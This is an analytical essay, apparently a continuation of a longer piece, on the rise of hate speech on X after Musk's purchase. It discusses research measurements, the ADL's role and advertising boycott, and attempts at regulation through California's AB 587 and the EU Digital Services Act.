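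The longest study, *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), covers January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers collected English-language tweets containing listed slurs from random five-minute periods each day, then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores rudeness and abuse, to discard the harmless ones. In a hand check, 91 of 100 remaining tweets were clearly harmful, compared with 44 of 100 before filtering. For comparison, the researchers collected tweets containing ordinary words such as "thing".

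Hateful tweets rose by about 50% after the purchase and the total number of tweets by 8%, so the share of hateful tweets rose by a little under 40%. The increase was 260% for transphobic slurs, 42% for racist ones and about 30% for homophobic ones. There were too few antisemitic slurs to measure, so this study supports the general claim that hate speech rose but can't confirm the ADL's figures on antisemitism.

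If the number of hateful tweets rose by 50% and, as Musk claimed, their total impressions fell by a third, each tweet must have lost about 56% of its views on average. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes, which correlated fairly well with views in 2023. Total likes on hateful tweets rose by 70%, and likes per hateful tweet rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7. CASM and ISD likewise found little change in how much people interacted with antisemitic tweets.

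Likes are an imperfect substitute for views. Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, a researcher at Spain's national research council, told Science Media Centre Spain (*Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X*, 2025) that Twitter had changed who could see and like tweets during the period. The objection is fair, but a loss of more than half the views per tweet should still have had some visible effect on likes. Musk's claim that reach fell is therefore doubtful, though only X has the data to settle it.

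### Measurements after free access ended

Hickey and colleagues lost access to Twitter's data during their study and had to use a much smaller sample for 2023. Before Twitter raised its prices, access to a tenth of all tweets cost $500 a month, according to The Algemeiner, a Jewish newspaper. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that academic access ended around September 2023 and that such a study was now basically impossible.

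Most later studies of X are counts or snapshots with no baseline from before the sale. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, ADL researchers found that antisemitic posts rose sharply on X but stayed fairly stable on Facebook. They thought the difference probably reflected content moderation, but warned that the two datasets were not directly comparable.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the Jewish Council for Public Affairs used OpenAI's GPT-4 to search for antisemitic posts on X between February 2024 and January 2025. They found 679,584, with 193 million views in total, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is an average of 284 views a post, but the average is a poor guide to how many views a typical post received. In an earlier set of posts that the center had reported to X, half had fewer than 1,000 views and a small number accounted for most of the total, according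 to Fortune (2023). In the newer study, X had acted on 12% of the most prominent antisemitic conspiracy posts, according to The Algemeiner's *X Acted on Just 12% of Top Antisemitic Conspiracy Posts, Study Finds* (2025).

CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism on five platforms, found that X's enforcement against Holocaust denial declined sharply in 2025, according to Israel National News. In August 2026, the Combat Antisemitism Movement judged nearly three-quarters of the X posts containing the word "Jew" in one 12-hour period to be antisemitic (Ben-David, 2026, *Nearly three-quarters of daily X posts mentioning Jews were antisemitic*). This figure can't be fairly compared with the 18% that Jikeli and Soemer found in 2022, because they searched for "Jews", and the singular may turn up more insults. Twelve hours is also a very short sample, since one news story can dominate half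 a day.

In January 2026, the ADL ranked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, last of six AI models at detecting and countering antisemitism, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The Forward reported that the ADL also studied extremist accounts on Instagram that year. Neither project measured hate speech on X.

### Criticism of the ADL's definitions

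Some critics think the ADL counts too much as antisemitic, especially where Israel is concerned. One of them is Aryeh Tuchman, who used to lead the ADL's Center on Extremism and now directs a research centre at the Nexus Project, which Fortune (2026) describes as promoting a more nuanced definition. In Nexus Center for Antisemitism Research's *Counting Antisemitic Incidents* (2026), Tuchman argues that the ADL's yearly audit of incidents in the US follows the ADL's own ideological definitions and blurs important differences between incidents related to Israel. Axios' *Assaults against U.S. Jews reach 46-year high* (2026) reports that the ADL had answered earlier criticism by saying it counts a protest against Israel only if there is clear evidence of antisemitism, such as stereotypes.

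The dispute is about the audit, and it matters less for the early Twitter figures. In the spring 2022 test, the ADL reported a tweet only if two experts agreed it was antisemitic, and staff dropped any that were reasonably debatable. About a third of the tweets it reported contained myths about Jewish power and greed. In the Indiana sample, only 3 of the 18 antisemitic tweets related to Israel. The definition matters more for later work, such as the ADL's test of how platforms handle user reports. That test included posts that use "Zionist" as a slur, and people who accept every other example might still disagree about some of those.

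### What the staff cuts caused

The layoffs can't have caused the first increase, because it began before them. Researchers at Montclair State University (2022) counted 4,778 tweets with hate terms in the first twelve hours of 28 October, the day after Musk took over and a week before the layoffs. Hickey and colleagues found that hate speech had started rising shortly before the purchase. They suggest that users expected Musk to loosen the rules and acted accordingly. Users of the message board 4chan had organised a campaign to spread antisemitic propaganda on Twitter around the takeover.

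Musk also drew new users, but they explain only a little of the rise. In the ten days after the takeover, people opened 3,855 accounts that went on to post at least one antisemitic tweet, more than triple the earlier rate. One of the researchers on the CASM and ISD study wrote in Fortune (2023) that 146,516 accounts posted such tweets over the whole study, so the new accounts were under 3% of the total.

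Ye had a larger effect. After his remarks, toxic comments, threats and attacks in tweets about Jews rose by 136%, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Since Elon Musk’s Takeover, Twitter Has Seen a Rapid Rise*. But he made them almost three weeks before the takeover, so the ADL's baseline already included some of the reaction. His remarks can't easily explain all of the further 61.3% rise. Remarks about Jews also can't explain why transphobic slurs rose the most, or why hate speech was still high the following May. Two events in April 2023 may also have contributed to the transphobia. Twitter deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy, and a beer advertisement with a transgender woman set off a boycott and a wave of abuse.

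The staff cuts are more likely to have affected enforcement, and therefore how long the rise lasted. The ADL's drop from 60% to 30% fits this, because someone has to read a trusted flagger's reports. But the proportion of tweets that later disappeared doubled, which seems to contradict it. Both findings could be true if Twitter lost the people who answered outside organisations but removed more tweets automatically, though no one outside the company has been able to check. The ADL's own test in early 2022 also showed that enforcement was poor when Twitter still had its full staff.

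To separate the effect of the cuts from the effect of Musk's policies, researchers would need a similar platform that cut staff without changing its rules or owner. Facebook in 2023 is the closest example. Meta had also laid off thousands of people, including some who worked on safety, yet the ADL found antisemitism on Facebook fairly stable that autumn. The comparison is rough, and Meta may have kept most of its moderators, but it suggests that layoffs alone do not produce a rise like the one on X, and that Musk's promise of looser rules and the return of banned accounts probably mattered more.

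## Whether companies can be relied on to protect users voluntarily

No US law required Twitter to keep most of the safeguards that Musk cut. This was Eisenstat's main objection to self-regulation, in which a company sets and enforces its own safeguards. In her May 2023 interview with DWT, she said she did not believe accountability would ever come from companies' "own good will to self-regulate".

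Eisenstat argued that social media companies usually make their money by selling advertisers access to users, so they train their algorithms to keep people on the platform as long as possible. The longer people stay, the more data a company collects about them, and the better it can persuade advertisers that it knows whom to target. Eisenstat did not think anyone had set out to make users angry, and she pointed out that extreme positive emotions hold attention too. Calmer posts are less likely to keep people scrolling. A safeguard that slows the spread of inflammatory posts can therefore cost the company money, and the company can drop it if no law requires it.

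Advertising also gives companies a reason to moderate, because few brands want to appear beside a slur. Advertisers provided about 90% of Twitter's revenue in 2022, according to Frenkel and Conger, so they could in principle have forced Musk to keep the old protections. Users also have some power. Eisenstat said Facebook would not notice if she left but would have nothing to sell if people left en masse.

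### The meeting with Musk

On 1 November 2022, Eisenstat and Jonathan Greenblatt, the ADL's chief executive, joined other civil-rights leaders on a video call with Musk. The call lasted 45 minutes, and Musk talked for about half of it, according to SFist's *Elon Musk Had a Zoom Meeting Last Night With Nonprofits* (2022). Free Press (2022), a media-advocacy group that took part, published a list of his commitments. He had said he would restore no banned accounts before the midterms, and afterwards only through a transparent process. He would keep enforcing the election rules, and the staff responsible would have access to Twitter's tools by the end of the week. He would also consult civil-rights experts and targets of online abuse about new policies.

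Greenblatt wrote that he was "cautiously optimistic", in a post reproduced in *Here’s what happened at Elon Musk’s meeting with civil rights leaders*. By the end of that week, Musk had laid off half the company.

Later that month Musk restored Donald Trump's account after a Twitter poll. In Trump's case he had kept his word about the timing, since the midterms were over. But he had also promised a "content moderation council", and the groups said they had heard nothing more about it. "We got a commitment he wouldn't replatform anyone until he had a transparent process," Eisenstat told Birnbaum (2022), in *‘Musk either changed his mind or lied’*. She did not consider a poll transparent when nobody knew who had voted. Less than two weeks later, she said Musk had "emboldened" bigots and seemed uninterested in advice to fund enforcement.

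Musk was hard to persuade on the call because he was short of money and already believed that Twitter had too many staff and removed too much content. Other companies were more receptive. A former employee of the Center for Technology and Society said that Google and TikTok seemed to listen to the ADL and that this sometimes changed how a platform worked, but gave no examples (Cohen and Kane, 2024, *Top Executive Leaves ADL Over CEO's Praise of Elon Musk*). When a company broke a promise, the groups could do little except complain publicly or ask its advertisers to leave.

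### The advertising boycott

They had begun to approach advertisers before the call. Nearly 50 organisations signed a letter asking Twitter's 20 largest advertisers to suspend their ads unless Musk committed to the existing safety rules. IPG, a large advertising broker, had already advised its clients to pause their Twitter ads for a week. Musk therefore made his promises under some financial pressure. The Hill's *Civil rights groups call for further action after meeting with Musk* reports that Jessica González, Free Press's co-chief executive, found the meeting productive but not encouraging enough to end the campaign.

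Later in November the ADL and eight other groups called for an advertising boycott, and the ADL briefly stopped its own ads. General Mills, Pfizer and Volkswagen were among the companies that paused theirs. Musk later said that advertising revenue had fallen by 50%, according to a summary published with Frenkel and Conger's article. Some advertisers had worried about the quality of discussion on Twitter, but it is unclear how many left because of the campaign.

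Musk went ahead with the amnesty for banned accounts despite a large loss of advertising revenue. Boycotts have two weaknesses as a way to protect users. Advertisers mainly care about what appears next to their ads, so a platform can satisfy many of them by moving the ads and leaving the hateful posts up. A boycott also reduces the money available for moderators, and Musk gave the fall in revenue as a reason for cutting staff.

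Boycotts are also hard to sustain. By the summer of 2023 the ADL itself was advertising on X again. Then Greenblatt posted that he had spoken with Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive, about hate speech, and called the conversation "frank and productive". White supremacists and other far-right activists responded with a campaign to ban the ADL from the platform. Musk joined in, replying to an Irish neo-Nazi that the ADL had "tried very hard to strangle X/Twitter", according to Cohen, in *Musk Fuels White Supremacist ‘Ban the ADL’ Campaign on Social Media*. In September Musk threatened to sue the ADL for defamation.

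Musk was right that the ADL had urged companies to stop advertising. But it was paying for ads on X when he made the accusation, and advertisers said his own erratic behaviour had put them off. The ADL paused its ads again in response, then resumed them about a month later. One former employee told Cohen and Kane that this looked hypocritical when the ADL had described the platform in its own research as a megaphone for antisemitism. An ADL spokesperson replied that its ads were an "antidote" to antisemitic and white nationalist ones.

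### Greenblatt's position and Eisenstat's departure

The ADL's leaders defended a more flexible approach to Musk. A spokesperson said the ADL had "called out" Musk when he was wrong and "credited him when he has gotten it right". This makes some sense, because a company that expects the same criticism whatever it does has less reason to change.

Greenblatt took this approach in November 2023. Musk had endorsed a post accusing Jews of pushing hatred against white people, and Greenblatt called this "indisputably dangerous". Musk soon wrote that "decolonization" and "from the river to the sea", phrases common among supporters of the Palestinians, implied genocide, and that X would suspend people who used them. Greenblatt called this "an important and welcome move" and praised Musk's "leadership in fighting hate".

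Some ADL staff thought the praise destroyed their credibility as critics of X. Others objected that Greenblatt was excusing Musk's views because Musk was willing to restrict criticism of Israel. Eli Pariser, a member of the ADL's technology advisory board, said he was considering resigning unless the organisation apologised and changed course. A company has less reason to keep a promise if it can earn praise just for making it, and Greenblatt had praised X for announcing a policy that it had still not put into effect by early January 2024.

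Eisenstat announced her departure from the ADL on 2 January 2024. She wrote on LinkedIn that with a "high-stakes US election approaching" she felt compelled to focus on how technology affects elections and democracy. The ADL gave the same reason, but a current ADL employee told Cohen and Kane anonymously that Greenblatt's praise of Musk had led her to leave. The Daily Beast's *Senior ADL Official Yaël Eisenstat Departs Organization* repeats that claim and adds that five current and former employees attributed her exit to Greenblatt's growing focus on pro-Palestinian and anti-Zionist activism. In the original article, however, most of the five described wider discontent, and the current employee was the one who directly explained her decision.

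The same employee and a former colleague said that Eisenstat had talked Greenblatt out of inviting Musk to speak at an ADL conference in November 2022. Their account makes a long-running disagreement plausible, but the public explanation may also be true, since she did return to election work.

### The Senate proposals and California's AB 587

Eisenstat preferred to protect users through law. In her November 2023 Senate statement, she accepted that AI companies were best placed to build safeguards but wrote that voluntary measures were "not sufficient in and of themselves". She suggested that the government explore requiring companies to meet agreed industry standards before releasing an AI product. These standards could include risk assessments and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system cause harm. She also wanted Congress to make AI developers publish regular transparency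 reports. Her proposals mostly concerned AI developers, but her reasoning also applied to social media, because she thought companies would not put safety first until their incentives changed.

The ADL had already helped pass AB 587, a California law on social media transparency, in September 2022. Eisenstat told DWT that state laws could also lead to a federal one, because no company wants to follow a different set of rules in every state.

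AB 587 applied to social media companies with yearly revenue of at least $100 million. They had to publish their terms of service and report to California's attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether and how the company's rules defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. It also had to include how many posts the company had flagged in each category, what the company had done about them, and how many times people had viewed the posts it acted on. A company that left out or misrepresented required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

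The law did not require companies to ban or remove anything. The view counts it did require would have helped outsiders check Musk's claims about the reach of hate speech. But they would have covered only posts that X itself had flagged, so a company that looked for less hate speech would have had less to report.

X's owner, X Corp., sued in September 2023, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The case depended largely on whether the reports were commercial speech. A state can fairly easily require a business to disclose plain facts about its product, as on a warning label. But a law that compels speech on a political subject usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

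The trial judge refused to block AB 587 because it only made companies describe policies they already had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed in September 2024. In the court's opinion, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the reports were not advertisements and would reveal a company's views on bitterly disputed subjects. Saying whether posts about election fraud are misinformation, for example, means taking a political position. Consumers might find the reports useful, but that did not make them commercial speech. Consumers might also want to know the political affiliations of a company's managers, but a law requiring the company to disclose them would not regulate commercial speech.

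The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. Smith suggested that a state could take a narrower approach by asking whether a company moderated certain categories without making it define them, or by requiring a sample of removed posts without an explanation. The court did not decide whether either would be constitutional.

Smith's argument is more convincing for the definitions than for the statistics. A company can report how many posts it removed without revealing much about its politics. But AB 587 made companies sort their figures into the disputed categories, so the court ruled against both requirements.

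In a settlement filed in February 2025, California agreed that the provisions on these categories violated the First Amendment and paid X $345,576 towards its costs. X dropped its challenge to the rest. Companies still have to publish their terms and describe how they moderate, including when people review automated decisions, but the settlement removed the figures that would have made their reports most useful. Jesse Gabriel, the law's author, was disappointed but told Politico that important provisions remained, according to Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the law "a smoldering wreck" and expected companies to answer in vague generalities.

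### X and the EU's Digital Services Act

European regulators have got further. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, to keep a public record of advertisements, and to give researchers access to data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA). The fine was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that its advertising record was unreliable. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers' access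 to public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. None of these breaches concerned staff cuts or a failure to remove hate speech.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and data access. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). If X does so, researchers may be able to resume some of the measurements that became almost impossible in 2023. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support its case.

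The duty to assess risks is closer to what Eisenstat wanted, but companies carry out the first assessment themselves. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. One of X's reports had classed the spread of such material as a low risk. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, so it had not yet penalised X under the DSA for the most serious failure.

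A new case against Meta suggests that the Digital Services Act could eventually affect staffing. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding, which Meta can still contest, that the company had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission's suggested remedies include "adequate training and resources" for human reviewers (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Eisenstat had given Musk similar advice four years earlier, but he was free to ignore it.

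### The objection that regulation leads to censorship

Critics of both laws fear that governments will use them to control speech. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that US officials have called the DSA a form of censorship and that the Justice Department described the fine against X as "regulatory overreach". The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, warned that if AB 587 stood there would be "no logical limit to government intrusion into social media", as quoted in its *Ninth Circuit Holds California Law Likely Violates Social Media Platforms’ Free-Speech Rights* (2024).

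A government can pressure a platform without ordering it to remove any posts. If officials choose the categories, demand figures for each and can sue over the answers, a cautious company may delete more than its own rules require. X argued something similar in its lawsuit, saying the reports would create public controversy and push companies to change their policies. The Ninth Circuit took these effects into account, and Smith noted that a company would face a backlash however it moderated.

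The Commission answers that it enforces the law objectively and that the courts can check its decisions. The fine supports this answer, since X could correct all three breaches without removing anyone's opinion. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of groups that campaign for civil liberties online, welcomed the fine in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025). Eisenstat replied that legislation sets basic guardrails and lets companies know the rules in advance.

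This reply works well for data access, honest design and plainly illegal material such as images of child abuse. It is weaker for disinformation and lawful but hateful posts, where a duty to reduce "risk" leaves officials more room to favour their own views. But self-regulation has a similar danger. Musk announced, without any vote by a legislature, that X would suspend people for using two political phrases.

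### Why Eisenstat still makes recommendations to companies

Eisenstat published advice for platforms before the 2024 and 2026 elections despite her doubts about their goodwill. In 2024, she and her colleagues conceded that relying on companies to "do the right thing" without regulatory and business incentives might seem "increasingly futile", but they still thought independent experts could influence public debate and point out where companies could act more responsibly. In 2026, Eisenstat and Hendrix wrote that they did not expect companies to do the right thing without those incentives.

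They explained that they were creating a public record. After violence connected to social media, executives often argue that it is unfair to hold platforms responsible. A dated list of practical steps makes it harder for executives to claim that they could not have foreseen the danger or done anything about it. Journalists can ask which steps a company took, and lawmakers can use the list when deciding what to require.

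Staff of the House committee that investigated the Capitol attack have already documented this kind of failure in a draft report on the role of social media. Eisenstat and colleagues cited the draft when they criticised platforms for ignoring the advice from 2020.
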